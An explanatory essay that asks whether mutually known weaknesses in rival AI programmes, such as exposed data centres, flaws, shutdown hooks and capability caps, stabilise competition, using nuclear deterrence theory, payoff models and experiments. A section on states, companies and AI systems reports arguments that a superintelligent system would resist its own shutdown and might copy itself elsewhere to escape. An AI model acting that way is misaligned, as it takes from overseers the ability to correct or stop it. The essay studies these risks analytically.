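# Could mutually known weaknesses in rival AI systems make competition more stable?

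## What mutually known weaknesses are and what stability means

Rivals sometimes restrain one another because each can do the other serious harm and neither can prevent it. Strategists developed this idea for nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. Some strategists now apply it to artificial intelligence, arguing that two competitors might behave more carefully if each could disable the other's systems and both knew it. Others argue that a known weakness invites attack.

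Two states might each know that the other could disable its largest AI training site, the data centre where developers build its most capable models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon complex at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the biggest site it tracks, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a large Chinese site in Inner Mongolia at about 170 megawatts. If Washington could disable Horinger, Beijing could disable New Carlisle, and each government knew both facts, would either act more cautiously?

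Mutually known weaknesses might make competition more stable, because a government that raced for a decisive lead would have to expect to lose its data centre before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a proposal on that expectation, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. But the same weaknesses can also encourage a first strike. If Beijing expects an attack on its data centre at Horinger next week, it has a reason to hit the American one at New Carlisle now. New Carlisle also has about six times Horinger's power, so Beijing might think it a good trade to lose Horinger and destroy New Carlisle. Nor would losing a data centre necessarily stop a project, since Epoch AI cautions that a whole data centre need not serve a single training run.

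### Deterrence and exposure

Deterrence means dissuading a rival from an act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. In 1954 the strategist William Kaufmann, quoted in Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), called it a special kind of forecast about costs and risks. President Zelensky made a deterrent threat in October 2026 when he declared a policy of answering strikes on data centres with strikes on data centres (Hyatt, *We always respond in kind*, 2026). Such threats can fail. By then, Ukrainian drones had begun a run of three strikes in four days on data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, after Russian attacks on Ukrainian data hubs (ABC News, *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure*, 2026). Both countries' sites were plainly exposed, and neither country held back. But they had been at full-scale war for more than four years, so the episode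 is weak evidence about rivals at peace.

Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when each can seriously harm the other, neither can prevent it, and both know this. By the late 1960s, for example, neither Moscow nor Washington could shield its cities from the other's missiles. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines provide it because an attacker cannot count on finding them all. When the two governments began negotiating limits on their forces in 1969, the accepted standard for stability was that each could suffer a large-scale nuclear attack and still retaliate with overwhelming destruction, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*.

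The nuclear version of the idea left cities exposed but protected the weapons, because exposed weapons can make an accidental war more likely. In the 1950s analysts worried that a surprise attack would catch American bombers on the ground, and by October 1957, Wilson recounts, the head of Strategic Air Command was already placing up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert. That made the bombers harder to destroy but also made it easier to start a war by mistake. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how a false alarm could launch the American bombers when the Soviets happened to launch theirs, and the two fleets could sight each other over the Arctic and conclude that war had begun.

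An AI training site can resemble either a city or a bomber on a runway, depending on what the country would use to retaliate. If it would use missiles or hacking units based elsewhere, the site is like a city, a valuable target that a rival can threaten without disarming the country. If the models running at the site would carry out the retaliation, the site is like the bomber, because destroying it would weaken the country's ability to strike back. This difference affects the first-strike advantage, which is how much better off a side is if it attacks first than if its rival does.

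### Two kinds of stability

In a 1958 paper on "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", the economist Thomas Schelling described how two adversaries who both want to avoid war grow tempted to start one, because each fears that the other will attack first. Crisis stability means that this temptation is absent, because neither side would gain by attacking first even if war seemed likely. Two states that keep all their missiles at sea come close to it, since neither could prevent retaliation by firing first. Schelling treated stability as a matter of degree, writing in 1961 that deterrence was more stable the less it could be upset by "political and technological events, information and misinformation, accidents, alarms, and mischief".

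Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side gains by building up further. The Soviet Union and the United States lacked it in early 1962, when Nikita Khrushchev learned that American officials had examined a plan for a first strike. According to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013), this was part of why he sent missiles to Cuba, and worries about whether Soviet forces would survive an attack also seem to have prompted a build-up of long-range forces. Acton argues that crisis stability and arms-race stability describe the same problem on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within days, move them within months, or spend years building more. A government that fears for its AI training site could likewise cut it off from outside networks within hours, copy the models elsewhere over several weeks, or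 start building an underground data centre that would take years to finish.

People also use "stability" much more loosely. Acton reports three senses that Edward Warner, an American arms control negotiator, distinguished: the absence of incentives to strike first or build up, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and a world of peaceful relations generally. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* uses only the first sense. An assessor would do well to use it too, because no shared weakness could bring about peace in general.

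Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1988 that even the narrow sense rests on a mistaken belief that states attack mainly because they wrongly think the other side is about to. David Yost later likewise objected that the idea of mutual vulnerability treated the characteristics of weapons as the decisive factor in going to war. Acton concedes that politics drives wars but replies that advocates of stability never denied it. They wanted to make sure that, once relations had broken down for some other reason, neither side would fire out of fear that the other was about to. This is a good reply, but it makes the claim for stability more modest. A shared weakness in AI might remove one motive for attack without reducing ambition or settling the dispute over Taiwan. Governments also may not want stability consistently. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that the United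 States pursued nuclear coercion alongside it.

### Preemption and preventive attack

Preemption means attacking because an enemy attack seems imminent. For example, Soviet war plans of the 1960s relied entirely on striking before the United States did. In a preventive attack, one side strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. A government would be doing this if it bombed a rival's half-built training site when no attack seemed imminent.

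The preventive motive may matter more for AI, since a lead in AI could help its owner extend that lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would act on this motive. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall et al. add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a similar gamble would be more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Reassurance could make such an attack less likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might credibly promise not to trample its adversaries after gaining a decisive advantage. It finds this hard when adversaries are already confident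 that they would be trampled, and more feasible when they are unsure.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it has hurt anybody, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The deterrent threat is therefore a threat of preventive attack, and the state that strikes first may believe it is enforcing the rules.

### Four kinds of weakness

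Proposals for mutual weakness in AI concern four different things. An exposed data centre is one that a rival can reach with missiles, drones or cyberattacks. An exploitable flaw is an unintended weakness that lets an outsider degrade, mislead or disable a system. A shutdown hook is a software, hardware or procedural mechanism left in place to stop a system on command. A capability cap is an agreed limit on what a system may do or on the computation used to train it.

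| Weakness | Deliberate? | Who can use it? | Is the effect reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed data centre | Usually a by-product of size; deliberate if states agree not to protect their sites | Any rival with the weapons or hackers to reach it | Partly: owners can rebuild slowly, but may lose data for good |
| Exploitable flaw | No | Whoever finds it, outsiders included | Often, through repair and backups; not if the attacker has stolen the model |
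| Shutdown hook | Yes | Whoever holds the command, or steals it | Usually: the operator restarts the system |
| Capability cap | Yes | Any party willing to break the agreement | The parties can restore the cap, but perhaps not the balance it protected |

The entry on lost data has a precedent. Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and in September the company concluded that it could not restore data it had hosted only at two of them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers recovered using copies held elsewhere. A trained model with a good backup might similarly survive the loss of its data centre, although the chips would be lost.

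Shutdown hooks resemble the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming without the right code. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions "Permissive Action Links for AI" among the ideas that scholars have drawn from nuclear history. A joint off-switch would go much further than this owner-controlled lock by letting two or more parties trigger a shutdown hook, either separately or only together.

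A capability cap counts as a weakness because a side that honours it gives up strength that might have protected it. Unlike the other weaknesses in the group, a cap can't be used to switch anything off. The exposure of the side that honours the cap depends on breakout time, which is how long a side that abandons the cap needs to gain a decisive lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* discusses using mechanisms in AI hardware for a related aim, which is to assure states that a rival's AI development will not undermine their nuclear deterrents.

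### What "mutually known" requires

Weaknesses in two rival AI systems are mutually known when each side knows about both and knows that the other does too. Common knowledge, a stricter notion from game theory, also requires each side to know that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack and escalates needlessly.

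A secret weakness cannot deter anyone. Suppose American hackers find a flaw that would let them ruin training runs at Horinger. While Beijing is unaware of the flaw, it will plan as though its runs will succeed. Washington can attack and has a reason to do so soon, because a routine software update might fix the flaw. If Beijing then discovers the flaw but thinks Washington has missed it, Beijing will probably repair it and carry on. Beijing has a reason to hold back only if it knows that Washington knows about the flaw. If Washington doesn't realise that Beijing knows this, it may attack a project that Beijing has already slowed down.

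Secrecy can also make a crisis worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state hit by a secret cyberattack might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised, and so overestimate its chances.

If a government discloses exactly where a rival is weak, the rival can fix the problem. The government can instead try to announce the threat and hide the method, but the vaguer its statement, the easier it is to disbelieve. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* recommends something similar for protecting American AI from theft and sabotage, with a detailed and largely classified policy for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement to influence adversaries.

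### States, companies and AI systems

Most of these terms imply that the rivals are states with armed forces and intelligence services, but companies own many of the targets in AI. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, and the New Carlisle site is named after Anthropic and Amazon. A company can lose a great deal from sabotage but generally can't lawfully retaliate in kind, so it must rely on its government or repair its own defences. Hatz lists the role of non-state actors in AI research among critics' reasons for distrusting nuclear comparisons.

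AI systems acting for a state or a company might look for flaws in the other side's systems, repair their own, or advise on when to strike. Unlike a city, an AI system might also escape an attack by copying itself to another machine. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would have a strong incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because shutdown would thwart almost any aim it had. They also see a version of Schelling's problem between people and machines, in which each side has a reason to move first because it fears the other. They present this as a possibility on which experts disagree.

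Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown from those with the authority to order them. A corrigible system does not resist, evade or disable the means of stopping it, even if its task is unfinished.

### What an assessor has to ask

Anyone judging a proposal to leave such a weakness in place has five questions to answer.

1. Does the weakness reward striking first? A side that can disable its rival and escape a serious reply has a temptation, whatever the proposal calls it.

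2. Will it last? Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence by sabotage to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Owners may also repair a flaw or harden a site, that is, protect it so that a rival can no longer disable it.

3. Who can trigger it? Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that some states may be unable to sabotage a threatening project, or to damage it enough, and that these states may then see few other ways to ensure their survival. The opposite trouble arises when criminals or third countries can pull the same lever as the two rivals.

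4. Will the AI system leave it in place? Nuclear strategists never had to ask this of a missile silo. The answer turns on how corrigible the system is, and on whether its idea of who is entitled to stop it includes a foreign rival.

5. Can both sides check it? Outsiders can see a data centre from orbit, yet Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, which for New Carlisle means somewhere between roughly 740 and 1,450 megawatts. What the models inside can do is harder still to establish. AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, escapes the easy counting that worked for planes and missiles.

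## Working out whether a weakness restrains a rival or rewards striking first

An exposed data centre can restrain a rival or tempt it to strike first. Arithmetic from the late 1950s helps show which effect is stronger in a given case.

### How a hostage restrains

Rulers once sent their children to live at a rival's court to guarantee a treaty. The rival could kill the children if the ruler broke his word, so the rival could believe the promise. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that a stable nuclear balance works in the same way, except that missiles let each government hold the other's population hostage without moving anyone. Such enemies can't sue each other for breaking an agreement, so hostages may be the only way for them to make a bargain.

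He also gave the example of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his prisoner go, but fears that the prisoner will call the police. Both want the release, but the kidnapper can't rely on the prisoner's promise of silence. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to secure his release by making himself easier to harm. The prisoner could confess to something that exposes him to blackmail, or commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

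Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the exact condition under which a hostage secures a promise. One person must decide whether to trust another, who would gain by abusing that trust. Let R be the second person's payoff if he keeps his word, T his payoff if he breaks it, and K the value he places on a hostage that he loses only if he breaks it. He keeps his word if K is greater than T − R. Suppose Washington has promised Beijing not to train models beyond some limit, and that keeping the promise is worth 10 to Washington and breaking it is worth 14. Washington will comply if breaking the promise would lose it a data centre that it values at more than 4.

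The condition assumes that Washington loses the data centre only if it cheats. Suppose the site is worth 10, and there is an 80% chance that Beijing would destroy it if Washington cheated and a 50% chance even if Washington complied. Cheating adds only 30 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of 3, so Washington cheats if it would gain more than 3 by doing so. Schelling made the same point about nuclear threats, which can deter only if they imply a promise not to attack an enemy who complies.

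It also matters what the hostage is worth to the side that holds it. The economist Oliver Williamson, who applied the idea of hostages to business contracts in the 1980s, distinguished this from its value to the side that gives it up. In Raub's main example, an employer pays to train an employee, who agrees to repay part of the cost if he leaves early. The hostage's value to the employer helps here, because the repayment covers some of the loss. Between military rivals, a hostage's value to its holder does harm, because it can give the holder a reason to attack. This makes a data centre a worse hostage than a child or a city. A king gained little by killing a rival's child while the treaty held, but Beijing would gain ground in AI by destroying Washington's largest training site, even if Washington had kept its word.

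Hostages can also convey information. An employee who buys a house near his new job suggests to his employer that he doesn't expect a better offer elsewhere. A government that chose not to harden its data centres might similarly suggest that it had no plans to provoke an attack, although it might just be unable to afford the work.

Only Raub's employer takes a risk, whereas two AI rivals would each have to trust the other. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub) studies hostages in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is closer to the rivals' situation. Each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. *Hostages as a commitment device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) also tested a model of hostage posting against several scenarios.

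### How fear of surprise attack works

A householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears can reinforce each other until two people who reason correctly start a fight neither wants.

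In Schelling's model, two sides each choose whether to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. In his main example h is 0.5, so both sides prefer peace. He then supposes that each side has a fixed chance, P, of attacking even when it should not, because of an accident, a mistake or a leader's irrationality. Both sides know these chances.

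If P is 0.2 on each side, restraint is worth 0.64 and attack 0.4, so both hold back and the risk of accidents is unchanged. If P is 0.8 on each side, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. The better policy switches from restraint to attack at P = 1 − h, which is 0.5 here.

This gives an unexpected answer to Schelling's surprise attack problem, because the two sides' fears do not build on each other. When P is below the limit for both sides, neither has a reason to attack and each can see that the other has none, so the risk of war stays at the accident rate. When P is above the limit for even one side, its rival attacks to try to strike first, and that side attacks too because it expects this, so war is certain.

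The limit can be low. If a successful surprise attack is nearly as good as peace, with h at 0.9, a 10% chance of an accidental attack is enough to set off a war. If the attacker could achieve surprise only half the time, the limit would rise to 55%. A side can therefore gain by making itself visibly worse at surprise attacks. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, Washington might gain from helping Beijing protect its retaliatory forces.

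When two rivals rely on imperfect warning systems, each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. An alarm that misses fewer real attacks will usually raise more false alarms. If Washington thinks an attack has become more likely, it will act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken American attack more likely. Beijing then has a reason to act on weaker evidence too. Schelling showed that both sides can end up with more sensitive alarms than they would choose under a binding agreement. Such an agreement is difficult to enforce because neither side can inspect the other's rule for interpreting ambiguous signals. AI could make this worse because a training run can fail from faulty chips, a software bug or sabotage, and a government that plans to retaliate with its own sabotage has to decide how much proof it needs.

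### A worked example

The payoffs below are invented for illustration. They show what each outcome is worth to Washington, first if a surprise attack would destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and then if the victim could still retaliate.

| Outcome | Retaliation destroyed | Retaliation survives |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side strikes | 10 | 10 |
| Washington strikes an unready Beijing | 9 | 1 |
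| Both strike | 3 | 0 |
| Beijing strikes an unready Washington | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that Beijing strikes. If the ability to retaliate would not survive a first strike, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) to Washington. Striking is worth 9(1 − p) + 3p, or 9 − 6p. When p is 0.1, waiting is worth 9 and striking 8.4, so Washington waits. When p is 0.4, waiting is worth 6 and striking 6.6, so Washington strikes. The two are equal when p is 1/4, and striking is worth more whenever p is higher than that.

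This threshold depends on how much Washington would lose from each mistake. It loses 1 if it strikes when Beijing would have held back (10 − 9), and 3 if it waits and Beijing strikes (3 − 0), so the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 1/4. A government that wants its rival to be patient can try to make peace more valuable to the rival, make a successful strike less valuable, or make it less disastrous for the rival to be caught unready.

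If retaliation survives, Washington's first-strike advantage falls from 9 to 1. Waiting is still worth 10(1 − p), but striking is worth only 1 − p. Washington therefore does better to wait even if it is almost sure Beijing will attack. If Beijing is certain to strike, both choices are worth nothing.

Protecting one side's ability to retaliate can make both sides less likely to strike first. Suppose Beijing's forces would survive an attack and Washington's would not. Washington has no reason to strike, and Beijing knows this. Beijing could still disarm Washington, but because it values peace at 10 and a successful strike at 9, it would do so only if it thought the chance of an American attack through accident or bad judgment was above 1/4.

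The calculation changes if one side expects to fall behind. Suppose Washington believes that Beijing's AI will soon overtake its own, so peace is worth only 8 to Washington. If a strike would destroy Beijing's ability to retaliate, Washington has a motive for preventive attack: it prefers to strike even if it is certain that Beijing won't, because 9 is more than 8. If Beijing could still retaliate, Washington waits as long as peace is worth more than 1. The prospect of retaliation therefore discourages preventive attack too, but it may not restrain a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it with nothing.

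Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied this motive in the laboratory. A declining player chose whether to accept a rising player's offer or fight, knowing that the odds of winning would shift towards the rising player before a second round. Players fought less often when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could commit itself in advance.

### Cities, weapons and data centres

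This arithmetic explains why nuclear strategists cared more about protecting weapons than about protecting cities. Schelling calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack might be as useful as 2,000 with only a 10% chance of surviving. An even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would be discouraging, but saving a large fraction of the retaliatory force could be more than enough, since the surviving weapons could inflict a prohibitive loss. He thought a weapon that could hurt only people was "profoundly defensive", because its owner gained nothing by using it first. He worried more about vulnerable weapons that were good at destroying the other side's forces, since their owner had to use them early or lose them.

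He therefore thought that Americans should perhaps hope their search for ways to detect Soviet missile submarines would fail, so that both sides could still retaliate. The United States had to search anyway, if only to learn how to hide its own submarines. The later dispute over missile defence was about the other half of the arrangement, whether to leave the cities exposed.

An AI data centre is valuable to its owner and also helps it compete. A rival gains more from destroying the site than from destroying a city the owner values equally, because the attack slows a competitor down. This is true even if the owner keeps all its retaliatory forces elsewhere. The attack is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs the damage from retaliation.

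Suppose peace is worth 10 to Washington, and slowing Beijing's programme would add 4. If Beijing's retaliation against New Carlisle would take away 7, attacking leaves Washington with 7, so it does better to keep the peace. A third country with very little AI industry might also value peace at 10 and gain 4 from the same attack, but lose only 2 to retaliation. Attacking leaves it with 12, so it attacks even if it doesn't fear being attacked. The exposure of data centres restrains rivals best when each has a lot to lose and gains little from delaying the other. Threats against ports or power stations might deter a state with few data centres, but carrying them out would mean a wider war.

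A country could try to separate the two functions by keeping its hackers, its missiles and copies of its models in protected places while leaving the large training site exposed. This would resemble the nuclear arrangement, in which weapons are protected and cities are vulnerable. But the better the copies could carry on the work elsewhere, the less the country would mind losing the site, and the less a threat to the site would restrain it.

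### The "suicide region"

A developer can also move first by releasing a powerful AI system before it is safe. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a shared disaster does nothing to prevent this, although fear of nuclear war did prevent a nuclear first strike.

Tan starts with a government considering a nuclear attack. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of attacking, π the chance that the attack destroys the enemy's arsenal, and D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. Waiting is worth zero, because peace continues. The government attacks only if V is greater than

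V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the attack has a 10% chance of destroying the arsenal, victory must be worth more than 910. If the chance is 90%, victory must be worth more than about 12. Retaliation would be equally destructive in both cases, but the attacker will probably escape it in the second. This result agrees with Schelling's, since exposed cities restrain an attacker only if the weapons aimed at them are likely to survive.

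In the AI version, V is the value of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human cognitive work, and π is the chance that the system does what its developer intends. If it doesn't, there is a catastrophe in which each side loses D. In the simplest case, the side that deploys first takes the whole prize, so its expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the other side's is −(1 − π)D. Both sides face the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so a developer prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/π, whatever the size of D.

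With π at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, this threshold is 10. If the prize is worth 100, deploying gives an expected payoff of 10 − 90 − 1, or −81, while letting the rival deploy gives −90. Each developer therefore races to deploy a system that it expects to do far more harm than good. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and here it runs from 10 to 910. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe to 200 raises the top of the range to 1,810 and leaves the bottom at 10, so greater danger widens the range. According to a version of the argument for general readers, published by the Lowy Institute, mutually assured destruction is no longer a deterrent in AI and has become "merely a baseline condition".

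The result depends on the assumption that waiting brings no safety. Tan compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous system now. Peace, in which nobody deploys, is an option in the nuclear case and is missing from the AI case. If it is put back, the difference between the two cases shrinks. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if the first developer waits. A little algebra then gives a threshold of

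V = (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π.

When r is 1, the threshold is 10, which is Tan's figure for the AI race. It rises to 100 when r is 0.9, 460 when r is 0.5, and 910 when r is 0, the same as in the nuclear case. Even a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back makes the threshold ten times higher, so the severity of a catastrophe does matter unless the rival is certain to go ahead.

Waiting might also give both sides time for safety research. Tan assumes that such research makes systems safer over time, but uses the same π for leading and following. If a developer expects that, should it wait, its rival will deploy a little later with a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, the threshold rises from 10 to 110. The effect reverses if a developer thinks its system is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own system a 20% chance of success and the rival's 10%, it will deploy first even if the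 prize is worth nothing, to keep the rival from doing so. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and thinks it helps explain why people who worry about AI still build it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation reach the opposite conclusion in a 2025 model, which Tan discusses. In their model, both sides can settle on developing AI safely if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, and that once it is under way each side should assume the other will accelerate. This is a disagreement about r. Algebra can't settle it, so a government needs evidence about what its rival would do if the government slowed down.

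The developers in Tan's model also cannot sabotage each other. The catastrophe drops out of the comparison because it falls on both sides equally, but a loss that falls only on the side that races would stay in. Tan therefore argues for making developers pay a large deposit, which they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. The threat of sabotage could have a similar effect. If a developer expected to lose hardware worth 5 by racing, its threshold would rise from 10 to 60. This is the best case for mutual vulnerability within the model, but it assumes that the rival can find the project in time and that the attack does not start a war.

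Knowing more about a rival may help at first and do harm later. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a developer while it shows that the rival is years from success. Once it shows that the rival is about to finish, the developer may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Sharing the prize would weaken that motive, but with the numbers above, the loser would have to receive almost half the prize before developers waited as long as would be best for the two sides combined.

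### What governments and experimental subjects have done

Calculations like these have failed badly before. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought that the United States should attack the Soviet Union at once. Field (2014) explains in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that von Neumann saw the confrontation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which attacking is best whatever the enemy does. In the worked example, this would mean valuing a successful strike at, say, 11 instead of 9, which would make it better than peace. Such an attack had wide support in Washington, but its advocates repeatedly lost the argument, including during the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962.

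A self-interested leader who prefers peace to winning a nuclear war, as in Schelling's model, has no reason to attack unless they fear an attack. Field's conclusion that deterrence works only because people are not the rational, purely self-interested players of standard game theory is therefore stronger than it needs to be. But the history shows how much depends on the value leaders place on victory relative to peace, which nobody can measure. An analyst who assumes that leaders value a decisive lead in AI above peace has already assumed that they will strike.

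Leaders may also misjudge the chance of an attack. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, examined how a national leader might come to order a nuclear first strike. Most of the plausible routes involved desperation and fatalism, such as a belief that total war was inevitable and the enemy would almost certainly strike first. Davis thought analysts usually gave too much weight to the vulnerability of weapons compared with these states of mind. A leader who believes war is certain has in effect set p at 1, and only the effect of surviving retaliatory forces on the payoffs could then remove the gain from striking first.

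Experiments have found that people will attack out of fear even when they can't profit by it. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which neither player had an incentive to attack. The possibility of being attacked still led a significant proportion of players to strike first. Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* describes them as paying to protect what they had left, although they would have earned most by doing nothing. A follow-up with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), found that people attacked out of fear, not spite.

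In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round a player could make a pure disarming strike by "deactivating" the other, who lost all earnings so far, faced much lower payoffs from then on and could no longer strike back. In some conditions as many as 80% of players struck. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust could greatly reduce hostility.

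Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons in *Arms Races and Conflict*, pairing 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on a "rocket". For AU$1.50, a player with more rockets could deactivate the other, who lost all previous lottery earnings and 90% of future ones. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, a strike deactivated both. Striking never earned the attacker any money, so players who cared only about money, and expected the same of their partners, would neither arm nor attack.

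| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Each player's rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players could see each other's rockets and neither started ahead, nobody struck a rival who had the same number of rockets. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, and all 12 pairs stayed at peace. In the other 17, one player got ahead, and in 13 of those someone struck, usually as soon as they had the advantage. This supports the view that players hold back when both are vulnerable and are tempted to strike when they can disarm their rival. Staying level cost money, since a player who bought every rocket spent AU$12 in a game where average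 earnings were about AU$31.50.

The result for hidden rockets counts against making weaknesses mutually known. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these players struck. They knew that a strike could be suicidal but not whether it would be, and this uncertainty probably restrained them. Schelling had seen the danger of knowing too much about a rival's condition. High winds had once put a large part of America's main bomber force out of action, and he thought it much better that neither side should learn of such moments in the other's forces. For AI, it may help if both governments know that each can hurt the other, but it may do harm if one can see exactly when the other's means of retaliation aren't working.

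A lead of just half a rocket made peace much harder, because one player could always disarm the other. But a large lead was safer than a small one. Of the 21 pairs in which someone struck, 15 were only half a rocket apart at the time, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A leader far ahead could wait and see whether the other began to catch up. If this carries over to AI, the most dangerous time may be when two rivals are close and the lead could change hands. Encouragingly, trade lowered the rate of strikes from 70% to 27% without giving the weaker player any more rockets.

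The percentages should not be taken as forecasts of how often governments would strike. A student who deactivates a stranger costs them some tens of dollars and kills nobody. Political leaders, as Davis notes, usually place enormous value on avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country, and they have staff who can slow down a rash decision. But the students had nothing to gain by striking, whereas a government might gain a great deal by disabling a rival's AI programme. Governments also decide in groups. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had individuals and groups of three play the preemptive strike game against each other, because earlier research had found that people become greedier when they belong to a group and more fearful when they face one. The differences between versions of a game are more likely to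 carry over to governments than the rates are, particularly the finding that people strike more often when they can see that the other side won't be able to strike back.

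## What the missile defence dispute showed about leaving both sides vulnerable

A government with a good missile defence could strike first and then stop much of the retaliation. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had to decide whether to build one, and in 1972 they agreed to leave almost all their cities exposed. Their arguments before the agreement and the weapons they built after it are the closest thing we have to a historical test of whether rivals are safer when neither can protect itself.

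### McNamara's argument against defending cities

By late 1966 President Lyndon Johnson was under pressure to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. Soviet engineers were installing interceptors around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American system, and Congress had voted about $168 million more than the administration requested, to prepare for production. The American design, Nike-X, had two layers of nuclear-armed interceptors. Long-range Spartan missiles would meet incoming warheads above the atmosphere, and fast Sprint missiles would attack those that got through.

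Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara opposed using the Nike-X missile defence system to protect American cities from a Soviet attack. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he reasoned that each government wanted to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, an ability he called assured destruction. If an American defence took that ability from the Soviets, he expected them to add missiles until they regained it. Both countries would then have spent a great deal of money, and a war would still kill about as many people as before.

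He estimated what this would mean for a war in 1976 in which the Soviets struck first.

| American programme | Investment cost | American deaths if Moscow does not react | American deaths if Moscow adds missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No city defence | None | 100 million | Not applicable |
| Defence of 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Defence of 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

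The last column assumes that the Soviets would add 200 mobile missiles to offset the smaller defence, or 650 to offset the larger. McNamara thought Moscow would base its decision on the opposite case, an American first strike. Soviet retaliation would kill 80 million Americans if the United States had no defence, but only 5 million if it had the larger one. In terms of Schelling's first-strike model, the larger defence would remove most of the penalty for attacking.

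These rough figures covered deaths from blast and fallout but not from firestorms or disease, and small changes in the pattern of attack changed them a lot. McNamara expected the real costs to be 50% to 100% higher. He also thought that unprotected cities would demand their own defences, raising the total to about $40 billion over ten years.

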